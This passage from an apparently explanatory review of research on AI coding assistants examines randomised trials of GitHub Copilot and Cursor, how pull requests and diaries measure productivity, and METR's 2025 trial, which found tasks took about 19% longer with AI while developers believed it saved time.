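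Only Microsoft supplied data on rank and length of service. Copilot raised pull requests by 39% among developers with shorter service and 13% among those with longer service. By rank, the increases were 40% for juniors and 7% for seniors. But the p-values for these gaps are 0.21 and 0.13, so chance could easily have produced them. The gaps are highly significant in the intention-to-treat analysis, but there the offer of Copilot also appears to have lowered the output of longer-serving developers by about 5%. Low take-up can't explain a loss, because it only shrinks a benefit towards zero. Either Copilot hindered these developers or the estimate is partly noise. The abstract's claim that less experienced developers gained more is plausible, but the trial does not settle it. The evidence on take-up is firmer, since 82% of shorter-serving developers eventually adopted Copilot, compared to 72%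 of longer-serving ones.

### When colleagues feel the effects

Developers review each other's code, so when an assistant helps one person write more, others have more to review. Suppose ten developers write equally many pull requests, share the reviewing equally and each spend eight hours of a 40-hour week on it. Five of them get an assistant and double their output. All ten now have over 40% more reviewing to do. The five without the assistant lose about three and a half hours of writing time a week, and their output falls by a ninth. The assisted group then produces 125% more than the other group, although its own output only doubled.

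This is a spillover, an effect of the treatment on people in the control group. When colleagues in the control group also benefit from the AI, the spillover has the opposite effect and makes the assistant look less useful than it is.

AI can add a lot of reviewing work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company's total had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The extra work may also fall unevenly. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), only the quarter of contributors who had been most active before Copilot clearly began to review pull requests in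 more projects after it arrived.

Assigning whole teams keeps much of this within one condition, provided that teams mostly review their own code. The manufacturer assigned whole teams, but Microsoft assigned about a third of its developers individually, and Accenture assigned all of its developers individually. The bias in these trials was probably small, because early versions of Copilot raised output far less than the agents at He and colleagues' company did, and few people in the treatment groups used Copilot at first.

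Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) offer some support for this in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*. They compared weeks of heavier and lighter Copilot use for each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers. They did not randomise access because they consider it impractical to take away a tool that everyone has. In weeks when an engineer used Copilot more, that engineer completed 20% to 40% more pull requests, while teammates completed only 1% to 2% more. The researchers made this comparison to check whether busy periods for whole teams explained their result. It also suggests that teammates neither gained nor lost much within the same week, though it would not show reviews piling up over a month.

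### What a pull request counts

Output counts can rise without any more work getting done. A developer with an assistant might deliver one feature as three pull requests instead of one, or write 40 lines of code where 15 would do. Becker and colleagues make this objection to experiments that count output, and avoided the problem in their own trial by having developers define each task before randomisation.

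The objection is strongest against counts of text. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which compared developers' activity logs with their survey answers, measured productivity by the number of characters typed. That number grew by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. The larger increase could mean that AI users got more done, or that they wrote longer code or typed more text that they then deleted.

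Commits and builds have a similar weakness. At Accenture, Copilot increased the number of builds by 92%, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, and the number of commits did not rise. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and running the code to see whether it worked. If so, some of the extra builds were failed attempts.

Their main defence of counting pull requests is that each company has slow-changing habits about how much work goes into one. The analysis compares developers only within a company, so differences between companies don't matter. But this does not fully answer Becker and colleagues, who worry that the assistant itself changes its users' habits. A better defence is that Microsoft gave its treatment group no instructions about workload, so developers had no obvious reason to inflate the count.

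Heilman and colleagues later tested directly whether developers were inflating their output by cutting work into smaller pieces, which would raise mainly the number of small pull requests. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same amount of time spent coding and browsing. The increase was larger, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files. It also remained, at 58%, when the researchers left out changes that affected only documentation and configuration files, which tend to be easy.

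He and colleagues had even more reason to suspect inflation, because the company they studied had made pull requests an official target. They found that adopting AI and continuing to use it led developers to submit about 46% more pull requests, though they don't insist on the exact size because access was not randomised. Over the period, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

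These tests make splitting an unlikely explanation for the rise in pull requests, but they don't rule out needlessly long code. Pull requests would also get larger if an assistant wrote 40 lines where 15 would do, so their size isn't evidence that the code does more, although it may. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that code in AI agents' pull requests had nearly twice the average redundancy score of code in human ones, 0.29 against 0.15.

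The purpose of the additional pull requests is also unclear. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug-fixing pull requests grew faster than the total. The researchers had no records of the original bug reports, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. They conclude that developers were not gaming the target, but do not claim that the extra code was valuable.

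Approval by reviewers provides some check on the value of code, provided they read it. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, and Cui and colleagues found no sign there that quality had dropped. A higher approval rate would be less reassuring at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68% and many of the remaining reviews were approvals without a comment.

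Counts for a whole project need even more caution. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, report that vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, went from 38 merged pull requests a month in 2023 to an average of 797 a month from January 2025 to June 2026. The typical size of a pull request stayed about the same, so splitting work into smaller pull requests doesn't explain the rise. But the number of contributors also grew steadily, and there is no comparable project without AI to show how much vLLM would have grown anyway.

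A count can also miss benefits. If Copilot saves a developer two hours and the developer spends them planning or helping a new colleague, the number of pull requests stays the same.

### A Microsoft trial with daily diaries

Butler and colleagues cared more about what developers thought of the tools and how they used them than about output. In summer 2023 they wrote to 10,000 randomly chosen engineers in their company. Of these, 337 completed an intake survey, and 228 both agreed to take part and worked in a country where the study could run.

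Those who already used Copilot carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned the rest either to start using Copilot or to go without AI coding tools for three weeks. They used block randomisation, sorting people into blocks by gender and by how far they agreed with two statements, "I like AI coding tools" and "I trust AI coding tools". They then drew lots within each block so that both groups would have a similar mix.

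Copilot had been available in the organisation for about a year, so people who had not used it had either not got round to it or decided against it. Many said they were too busy to try a new tool. The results therefore apply to late adopters, and people too busy for a new tool are probably also less likely to join a study about one.

About a quarter of the control group tried AI tools during the three weeks, and about a quarter of the treatment group never used them. To study how beliefs changed, the researchers kept only the 106 people who had followed their instructions, written at least one diary entry and completed the closing survey. Of these, 35 were in the treatment group, 29 were in the control group and 42 had been using Copilot all along. This selection undid some of the balance the lottery had created. Although assignment had been blocked by gender, the final treatment group had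 ten women and the control group had three. An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept everyone who could still be measured.

Every working day, participants received a message asking them to rate their productivity and energy from 1 to 5 and to describe their day. Those with Copilot also wrote about how they had used it, and those in the control group about how they might have used AI. The researchers collected 1,235 entries, an average of 8.4 per person. They analysed free-text survey answers by open coding, a form of thematic coding in which the labels are drawn from the answers rather than set in advance. For the diaries, they mostly describe recurring themes and illustrate them with quotations, without saying how many people raised each one. The diary findings therefore show what kinds of experience occurred, but not how common they were.

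### Beliefs changed and the logs did not

The treatment group answered the same survey questions before and after the three weeks, and their views of the tools became more positive. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Agreement that they generate correct code rose only slightly, from 2.71 to 3.0 (p = 0.051), and trust did not change significantly.

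In the intake survey, 86% of experienced users thought AI coding tools were useful, compared to 44% of people with little or no experience. The survey alone could not show whether this gap arose because using the tools wins people over or because people who expect to like them try them first. The change during the trial suggests that experience does win some people over.

A control group is useful even for studying opinions. Agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose from 4.22 to 4.46 in the treatment group and from 4.23 to 4.46 in the control group, so the cause was probably something other than Copilot, perhaps the constant news about AI at the time, as Butler and colleagues suggest. Without a control group, researchers might have reported that working with Copilot makes developers more confident. Butler and colleagues used the control group less well for their main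 findings. They tested whether ratings changed *within* the treatment group, when the lottery would have let them test whether ratings changed *more* there than in the control group.

The software logs showed no clear effect. The researchers tested whether the treatment group changed more than the control group between the six weeks before the trial and the three weeks of the trial. The groups' changes differed by 0.1 pull requests (p = 0.9), and the results for code changes and time spent in development tools were no clearer.

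This is weak evidence that Copilot made no difference. Microsoft's larger trial, with 1,521 developers over 29 weeks, had a standard error of 3.8 percentage points for the effect of the offer. Adjusting that for the 64 people in this trial's final treatment and control groups gives roughly 19 points, before allowing for the shorter period, so even a real rise of a third in pull requests could have been indistinguishable from chance. Butler and colleagues say that the trial may have been too small and too short. Yet they list its statistical power for pull requests as 1.0, which would mean that it was certain to detect an effect. Power depends on the size of the effect being tested for, and they don't say what size they assumed.

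The researchers labelled the themes in 99 free-text answers, some of which contained several, and 84% of the 129 labels were positive. The abstract wrongly presents this figure, the one most likely to be quoted from the trial, as the share of participants who reported positive changes in how they worked. Someone who praised Copilot for saving time, replacing web searches and writing documentation could count three times, while someone who answered "no change" would count once. Even a correct percentage of participants would not conflict with the logs, because developers can enjoy avoiding dull work without finishing more work. Wittig and colleagues also found that, across the literature, opinions of AI assistants are more favourable than measurements.

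### What people write at the end of the day

The diaries help explain why the logs showed so little. People with access to Copilot reported using it in only 56% of their entries. On other days they had meetings, were on call for emergencies, or were working on files that Copilot handled badly. A day in meetings and a day spent ignoring Copilot's suggestions can both appear in a log as a day without AI. Few people answering a closing survey would remember why they didn't use the tool on a given day two weeks earlier.

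They also showed that many developers were asking Copilot questions they would otherwise have typed into a search engine, a use that hardly anyone had mentioned in the intake survey. Researchers can't list a use as a survey option if they don't know about it, and developers may not think to mention a habit that has become routine.

Repeated diary entries from the same person show opinions shifting in both directions. One developer was glad of Copilot's help with comments, then excited when it proposed a whole function, then deflated when several names in the function turned out to be slightly wrong. On another day, Copilot copied an identifier that should have been new, and the developer wondered whether a tool that needed so much checking would save any time. A single rating at the end would average these episodes into mild approval and lose the reasons, which someone improving the tool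 or training its users would need.

Another participant described the same three weeks rather differently in the diary and in the closing survey. The diary mentioned "amazingly accurate suggestions" on one day and useful help with an unfamiliar language on another. In the survey, the participant recalled fewer than five occasions when Copilot had supplied an answer, and said that otherwise it had only saved some typing. The diary is probably the better record of the good days, but the survey answer may summarise the whole period better because it also covers the uneventful ones. On average, participants wrote entries on little more than half of the roughly 15 working days, and they may well have skipped the busiest or dullest.

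Developers who write a diary entry the same day still have to imagine how the day would have gone without Copilot, so one developer's report that its suggestions had made the day's work 50% more productive is a guess. Developers in both groups also rated their productivity each day, which did not require them to imagine a different day. Comparing the two groups' average ratings would show whether access to Copilot made developers *feel* more productive, but Butler and colleagues do not report that comparison.

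Keeping a diary can also change the behaviour it records. People in the treatment group were asked every day how they had used Copilot, which may have reminded them to use it. Those in the control group had to imagine every day how AI might have helped them, which may be one reason why a quarter of them used it when they were supposed to do without it.

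## Randomising tasks instead of people in METR's 2025 trial

Experiments that give every participant the same tasks use artificial work, while those that count output from real work can show an increase even when no more work gets done. Becker and colleagues designed METR's 2025 trial to avoid both problems. They took tasks from developers' own to-do lists and randomised each task, instead of each developer, to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although the developers believed it had saved them time.

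### From to-do list to finished code

The 16 participants had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. They averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and most had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

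Each developer began by listing issues, the open-source term for pieces of work such as bugs to fix and features to add. The developers wanted to do this work anyway, and about half of the issues existed only on the list made for the trial. METR asked them to break up any issue that would take more than two hours. The developers then forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it.

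A simulated coin flip assigned the issue to a condition only after that. Developers could use any AI tool or none on AI-allowed issues, but no generative AI on AI-disallowed ones. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for Cursor and taught everyone the basics in a 30-minute call.

Developers worked on their issues in any order they liked, usually while recording their screens. When they finished one, they submitted a pull request, and another developer typically reviewed it and asked for changes. Participants reported how long they had actively worked before and after the review, including time spent on the requested changes but not time spent waiting for the reviewer.

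One issue came from stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function that splits text into sentences treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip came up as no AI, and the fix took 24 minutes, with no changes after review.

In all, developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each.

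### Why the list comes before the draw

METR measured the time per issue, and the list defined each issue before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed on it. Splitting the work on an issue into several pull requests would therefore not have changed the result, and developers couldn't save their harder issues for the AI-allowed condition.

Assigning issues also meant that every developer worked in both conditions. A slow programmer, or one with an awkward project, lengthened the times on both sides of the comparison. If METR had instead given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, their differences in speed would have swamped the result. With a standard deviation of half the average, which Prechelt found typical of programmers, the difference between two groups of eight has a standard error of

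50% × √(2/8) = 25%

This gives a margin of error of about 50 percentage points in either direction, whereas METR's was under 20.

Randomising tasks also made it easier to exclude developers without biasing the comparison. METR stopped collecting work from three developers, two because their projects had paused and one because they had used AI widely on AI-disallowed issues. In a trial that randomises people, removing someone who broke the rules from one group can leave that group unusually compliant. Here METR removed that developer's issues from both conditions, so the comparison among the remaining developers stayed fair.

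Random assignment still left an imperfect balance of AI-allowed and AI-disallowed issues within each developer's list. One contributor to Flair, a language-processing library, completed 12 AI-allowed issues and five AI-disallowed ones. If that person's issues took unusually long, the extra AI-allowed issues would make AI look slower than it was. The forecasts help correct for this, because developers with long issues tend to forecast long times.

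### How the 19% comes about

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression on the logarithm of time, like the one in the Google trial:

log T = a + b × AI + d × log F + error

T is the total working time on an issue, before and after review. "AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, *d* describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and the error covers everything else.

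Take two issues with the same forecast, one in each condition. The terms *a* and *d* × log F are the same for both, so the predicted logarithms of their times differ only by *b*. On the original scale, this is a ratio of times:

time with AI allowed ÷ time without AI = eᵇ

In this trial *b* was about 0.174. The percentage increase in completion time is eᵇ − 1, or about 19%, so an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI takes about 119 minutes when AI is allowed.

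Becker and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer completion times with AI. On the log scale this is roughly 0.02 to 0.33, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 and a p-value of about 0.03. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with either a negligible or a severe slowdown, but much less compatible with the large time savings many people expected.

Developers in the trial took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. At that rate, 100 minutes' work takes 119 minutes, so they got about 16% less done per hour. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025), a generally careful review of the trial, mistakenly describes the result as a 19% fall in productivity.

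### Correcting for harder issues

Without the regression, the slowdown looks much larger, with the average AI-allowed issue taking 34% longer than the average AI-disallowed one. But the AI-allowed issues were somewhat harder. Before the coin flips, developers had forecast that these issues would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared to 106 minutes for the others. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it still distorts a comparison of averages.

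Suppose an AI-allowed issue with a forecast of 60 minutes takes 90, and an AI-disallowed issue with a forecast of 40 minutes takes 50. The first took 80% longer than the second, but only 20% longer relative to their forecasts, because it took 1.5 times its forecast and the second took 1.25 times. The regression makes this kind of correction across all 246 issues and estimates *d* from the data.

This works even if the forecasts are inaccurate. If developers always expect to finish in half the time they end up needing, they make the same mistake in both conditions and *a* absorbs it. The assigned condition must not influence the forecasts, and it could not, because developers made them before the draw. A difficulty rating given after the work would be useless here, because AI help might have made the issue seem easy.

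Good forecasts also reduce noise. The correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6, so forecasts accounted for roughly 36% of the variation in time between issues. Removing that much variation improves precision about as much as increasing the number of issues by half.

The difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 34% and 19%. The forecasts for AI-allowed issues were about 9% longer, and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 still leaves a slowdown of 23%. The rest of the gap may come from the logarithms, which give less weight to a few issues that took extremely long. Becker and colleagues note that eᵇ equals the ratio of average times only if the errors behave alike in both conditions. If AI occasionally led a developer into a very long dead end, the average time, which matters to an employer who pays for all the hours, would rise by more than the regression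 shows.

### Checks on the data

The researchers repeated the analysis in many ways. Some of the results were:

| Analysis | Extra time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Main regression | 19% |
| Raw averages, ignoring forecasts | 34% |
| Without 25 early issues assigned by a different random method | 20% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | 14% and 23% |
| Recorded issues, using reported times | 24% |
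| Recorded issues, using the length of the recordings | 25% |
| Only developers with similar editors in both conditions | 24% |
| Only developers who failed to finish none of their assigned issues | 21% |
| Only developers who failed to finish none of their AI-disallowed issues | 42% |

Regressions that left out the forecasts, used forecasts of completion time with AI instead of without it, or allowed for differences between developers also showed a slowdown. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from the method of analysis. But all these estimates use the same issues, so a flaw in how issues entered the dataset would affect all of them.

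The recordings matter because the main outcome relied on working times that developers reported themselves. Reporting these times is much easier than answering a counterfactual question, but developers could still have misjudged them. On the issues with recordings, the self-reported and recorded measures differed by only one percentage point.

Recordings also showed whether developers kept to their assigned condition. Among 54 labelled recordings of AI-disallowed issues, the researchers found three in which the developer used AI, at least one apparently by accident. The rules let developers work without AI on AI-allowed issues, and they did so in 16.4% of the labelled recordings of those issues. Newman points out that such mixing can only make the conditions more alike, so it can't create a slowdown.

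The estimated 19% slowdown may understate the effect of using AI, because AI use differed between the conditions by only about 78 percentage points. Dividing the estimate on the log scale, 0.174, by 0.78 gives 0.223, or 25% more time on issues where developers did use AI. This figure is rough because the researchers labelled shorter recordings first, and AI use may have differed on longer issues.

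Missing issues are a more serious concern. Developers had promised to finish everything on their lists, but they left 13 issues undone and deliberately dropped 24 others. Newman counts only the 13, whose nearly even split (seven AI-disallowed, six AI-allowed) seems harmless. The 24 dropped issues included 11 that turned out to be too hard, five that were no longer relevant and three that someone else had already done. If developers gave up on hard issues mainly when they couldn't use AI, the results make AI look worse than it was.

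Developers said that the assigned condition had not influenced these decisions, and the researchers reviewed the dropped issues by hand and agreed. But a fair coin produces a split at least as uneven as 136 to 110 only about one time in ten, and selectively dropping AI-disallowed issues would also leave a surplus of AI-allowed ones. If all 11 hard issues were AI-disallowed and would have taken twice as long as others with the same forecast, including them would reduce the slowdown from 19% to about 12%. Even under this pessimistic assumption there would still be a slowdown, though it would no longer be clearly distinguishable from chance.

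Twenty-seven issues had not gone through review by the end of the trial, so the researchers estimated their review times using the average time developers spent on revisions in the same condition, which was 15 minutes with AI allowed and nine without. As a test, they assumed a full hour for the unreviewed issues in one condition and no time in the other, then swapped the two. These two assumptions produced the 14% and 23% in the table.

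### Sixteen people or 246 issues?

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to calling the trial a randomised controlled trial, because the same 16 people worked in both conditions and there was no control group. The objection is partly about terminology, since the trial did have a control group of issues, and randomly assigning issues makes the comparison fair just as randomly assigning people would. Recht would have preferred a simple summary of the average times and their spread in each condition, but that would have put the 34% first, even though the forecasts showed that one condition had harder issues.

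He also objects that the regression assumes AI has the same effect on everyone. That assumption would be a problem for predicting how AI affects a particular developer, but it matters much less for estimating the average effect, because random assignment makes *b* a sound estimate of the average difference on the log scale even if AI helps some developers and hinders others.

The small number of developers is a bigger problem for the confidence interval. The standard calculation treats the 246 issues as independent, although issues by the same developer have much in common. Researchers can allow for this by clustering the standard errors, which means treating each developer's issues as a group when calculating the uncertainty. This usually widens the interval.

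In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) recommend clustering standard errors when researchers have assigned whole groups to a condition, or have sampled some groups from a larger population that they want to draw conclusions about. They argue that similarity within groups is not in itself a reason to cluster. In a simulation, they set the treatment effect to +1 in half of 100 groups and −1 in the other half, so the average is zero. The clustered standard error is 25 times as large as the ordinary one, but the ordinary one is correct because the sample includes people from all 100 groups.

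If the researchers had data from only 16 of those groups, the treatment might, by luck, help in ten of them and harm in six. Unlike the ordinary standard error, the clustered one would account for that luck.

METR randomised individual issues and did not choose its developers at random, so Becker and colleagues used ordinary standard errors for their main result. They report that clustering the standard errors by developer made little difference. Another method, which repeatedly drew new samples of developers and then of issues within each developer, gave a somewhat wider interval. Ordinary standard errors are defensible for estimating how AI affected these 16 people, but the wider interval is more relevant to most readers, who want to know about other developers. An interval that starts at 2% can't widen much before it includes zero. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI would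 not have saved similar developers much time than that it would have slowed them down.

The effect seemed to vary between developers, with individual estimates showing a slowdown for three quarters of them, but each estimate is based on about 15 issues. The participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* learned from the researchers that the interval for their own estimate ran from 40% less time with AI to 200% more, a range so wide that it is almost uninformative.

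Recht asked METR to publish the times so that others could run their own checks, and METR has released the data and code. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, uses them in an exercise for statistics students and suggests a hierarchical model, which estimates the average effect and how much it varies between developers together. With only 16 developers, the estimate of the variation would be imprecise.

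### Choosing what to do first

Random assignment protects against differences that exist before the assignment. Developers chose the order of their work afterwards, knowing which issues allowed AI. Recht argues that this undermines the comparison, because people get better with practice and slower when they are tired. If developers did their AI-disallowed issues while they were fresh and the others late in the evening, the slowdown from fatigue would look like an effect of AI.

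Practice and fatigue bias the result only if they affect the two conditions unequally. If tiredness made work take 10% longer, and developers were tired for 70% of their AI-allowed issues but only 30% of the others, the AI-allowed issues would take about 4% longer as a result, far less than the 19% slowdown the trial measured. No developer reported choosing an order like this, but Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

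Carry-over is also possible, since what developers learn from AI on one issue may speed up a later AI-disallowed one and hide some of AI's benefit. The researchers could have reduced this problem by fixing the order of the issues. METR announced in its recruitment notice that it would randomise the order slightly, but it dropped the idea, which kept the work closer to normal. Developers also sometimes worked on several issues at once, which makes it harder to tell how much time they spent on each.

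The developers also knew whether they could use AI on each task, and might have worked extra hard without it to show they didn't need it. Newman argues that this extra effort would have faded over the trial, but that the slowdown persisted. This is some evidence against the explanation, though recording their screens gave developers a reason to keep up their effort throughout.

Hourly pay is a less convincing objection. In the online discussion of the participant's post, one reader argued that it rewarded slow work. But developers were paid hourly in both conditions, so this would explain the result only if they took more advantage of it when they could use AI. Becker and colleagues reply that paying for each finished issue might have encouraged developers to split up their issues or lower their standards.

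### When an issue grows

Listing issues in advance sets the number of issues but not exactly how much work each involves. "Add tests for the login page" could mean three tests or thirty. If AI makes tests easier to write, a developer may write more, spending longer on the issue but also getting more done.

There is some sign of this. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on AI-allowed issues. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and the researchers told Newman that automatically generated files make line counts extremely noisy. They had also looked at many measures, so one or two were likely to show a gap by luck. When they read the code, they noticed only a slight tendency towards more tests and comments.

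They also asked developers whether AI had led them to expand their issues. Those who said yes were slowed less than those who said no. Newman considers this perhaps the strongest evidence that growing issues did not cause the slowdown, but it is weak because it compares two small groups based on developers' own impressions. Developers who benefited most from AI may also have had the most time left for extras, which would produce the same pattern even if the extras took a lot of time. Some of the 19% slowdown could therefore be additional work. To measure how much, someone would have to compare the finished code with what the issue had asked for, without knowing whether AI had been allowed.

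### Which issues and which projects

The trial could randomise only the issues that developers listed, and the participant quoted above left some out. They did not want to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI. They also left out large, open-ended projects, which were hard to describe as neat issues but where AI might have helped more. Another developer described the trial's issues as normal work "sampled from the small end". The comparison is still fair for the issues included, but it probably misses some of the work where AI was most useful.

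The same can happen with people. During recruitment, nobody objected to giving up AI on half of their issues, but one participant said afterwards that it would put them off taking part again. This reluctance became a much bigger problem in the trial METR began in August 2025.

The projects were also unusual. Most programmers don't work on a million lines of code that they have known for five years, with reviewers who insist on a particular style. AI could tell these developers little about their own code, and its output had to meet a high standard. These figures are averages, though, and the projects varied widely. One had ten contributors and another had over 3,000, and one was only two years old. The issues were unevenly spread, with 39 from stdlib and just two from Transformers, a popular library for running AI models. The trial's result is an average over this mixture of projects and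 issues, and a different mixture could have given a different number.

### The limits METR set

Becker and colleagues state that their trial does not show that AI slows down most software developers, since they don't claim that their participants or projects are typical. It also provides no evidence about work other than programming. The same developers may have saved time on some of their tasks, and might have saved more with better prompts, tools adapted to their projects or much more practice. When readers of the participant's post debated how far the result applies, one of the researchers replied, "We definitely do not claim that AI broadly slows down programmers!"

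The trial's results also reflect the tools available at the time. Developers completed most of the issues in February and March 2025, before the release of models such as Claude 4 Opus. According to Newman, none of them had adopted Claude Code or Codex. By mid-2025, the participant found it plausible that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier but much harder to believe that it still did. Becker and colleagues also expected progress. In preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a solution to issues from several of the trial's projects, though they tended to leave out documentation and important tests.

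## What developers said and what recordings showed in METR's 2025 trial

Before random assignment, the developers in METR's trial forecast that AI would cut the time their issues took by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that AI had cut the time by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase. For an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI, developers believed they needed about 80 minutes with it, but they needed 119.

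Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result, and their forecasts were further off than the developers'. The 34 economists, mostly academics and doctoral students, predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 39%. The 54 machine-learning experts, from universities and leading AI companies, predicted 38%. Both groups had read a description of the design and the projects. They also knew that many developers were new to Cursor, though the preliminary data they saw put the share who had used it at 25%, and the final figure was 44%. The researchers paid most of the forecasters up to $50, depending on accuracy. Under the payment formula, a forecast of 39% less time earned about $18.

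METR (2025) considers this overestimate better established than the slowdown, and thought about titling the trial's main graph "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The arithmetic supports this, since on the log scale the measured effect is about two standard errors from no effect but about five from the 20% saving that developers reported. METR chose a title about the slowdown anyway, because it trusted the measurement and did not want to play down a result that surprised its own staff. It also expects the overestimate to carry over to more settings than the 19% slowdown does. That is less certain, since the freelancers in GitHub's 2022 trial underestimated how much time Copilot saved them.

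### Wrong about AI, not about time

These developers judged fairly well how long their issues would take. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for AI-allowed issues and 0.59 for AI-disallowed ones. The gap is therefore probably not just another example of programmers' notorious tendency to misjudge how long work will take.

A correlation only shows that developers could tell long issues from short ones. Someone who forecasts exactly half the actual time for every issue would still get a perfect correlation of 1. On average, developers' forecasts were close for the AI-disallowed issues, which they expected to take 106 minutes without AI and which took about 100. They were far too optimistic about the AI-allowed issues, which they expected to take 87 minutes with AI and which took about 135. Both actual times are calculated from the overall average of two hours and the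 34% gap between the conditions.

The developers had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on issues where they had forecast a time saving of a third or more, and the smaller the saving they forecast, the more it slowed them down. If this pattern is real, a team could rely on its developers to choose which tasks to give to AI, but not to say whether AI saves time overall.

Developers made two forecasts for each issue, one with AI and one without. In the exit survey, they gave a single estimate, for all issues together, of how much faster or slower AI had made them. The forecast and estimated effects of AI were still almost the same. Either the trial hardly changed what developers believed, or they based both answers on the same general impression, as participants in GitHub's trial may also have done.

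### Notes, interviews and 143 hours of video

METR asked its developers for far more information about their work than most trials do. Developers wrote notes on each issue, including which AI models they used and where, and rated the effort it took from 1 to 5. Most had one to four short calls with the researchers during the trial. At the end, they completed a survey and a 30- to 60-minute interview. Some interviews took place the day after a developer's last issue and others about six weeks later, when the details of the work would have been harder to remember.

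Becker and colleagues sorted excerpts from this material by thematic coding. They warn that they often asked targeted questions to follow up their own hypotheses and can't rule out that this biased the answers. For example, their interview guide has a neutral question about whether the size of issues changed, followed by a leading one about whether "AI pushed you to go bigger". The instructions for the notes also gave examples of what to write, including that Cursor had implemented most of the code after a simple prompt.

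The screen recordings don't depend on anyone's memory. People who knew both programming and Cursor labelled what developers were doing in 128 recordings, to within about ten seconds. These recordings totalled 143 hours, or 29% of all the time developers worked. The researchers then dropped recordings that were faulty, showed forbidden use of AI, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. This left 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours.

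With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead wrote prompts, waited for output and reviewed it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%, or about 11 and 5 minutes of a two-hour issue. They also spent somewhat more time idle.

One developer said AI took a couple of minutes on larger changes, while another reported never waiting more than about 20 seconds. In the labelled recordings, waiting for AI took up an average of 4% of the time, so waiting alone can't account for much of the slowdown. But one developer browsed Twitter while the AI was working, and unrelated activity had a separate label, so some waiting time may have been labelled "idle". The labelled sample also leans towards short issues, and agents may take longer and go wrong more often on long ones.

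Recordings like these show how developers spent their time, but not how long the same issue would have taken without AI. To explain the slowdown, the researchers had to combine the recordings with their other evidence.

### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues listed 21 things that might have caused or contributed to the slowdown, and sorted them by the evidence for each.

| Verdict | Possible causes |
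|---|---|
| Evidence for (5) | Too much optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unusual issues; issues that grew; the order of work; which developers took part; trading speed for ease; poor first versions; lack of skill with AI; waiting for output; not getting the best out of the models |
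| Evidence against (6) | An unfamiliar editor; breaking the rules or not using AI; dropped issues; the way of measuring time; the statistical method; outdated models |

The table is a useful list of possible causes of the slowdown, but the conclusions about them are rather weak. Many depend on comparing the slowdown in two subgroups, and the trial was too small for that. If the issues are split into equal halves, the standard error of the difference between the halves is about 0.16 on the log scale, twice that of the overall effect. If AI made no difference to completion time in one half and added 37% in the other, the gap would only just be distinguishable from chance. With 21 possible causes and often several comparisons for each, some will appear to matter by luck. The researchers call the analysis speculative and warn against relying on any single piece of it.

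The first cause in the table, optimism, is also different in kind from the others. It explains why developers kept using AI but not why AI slowed them down. AI was optional on AI-allowed issues, so a developer who noticed the slowdown could have stopped using it. The only evidence for the optimism is the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured.

The evidence for the AI's low reliability is more varied. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue, then threw the result away and wrote the code by hand.

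### Knowing the code

For roughly the second half of the issues, developers rated how familiar they were with each type of task before they knew whether they could use AI. The slowdown was larger on the issues they knew best.

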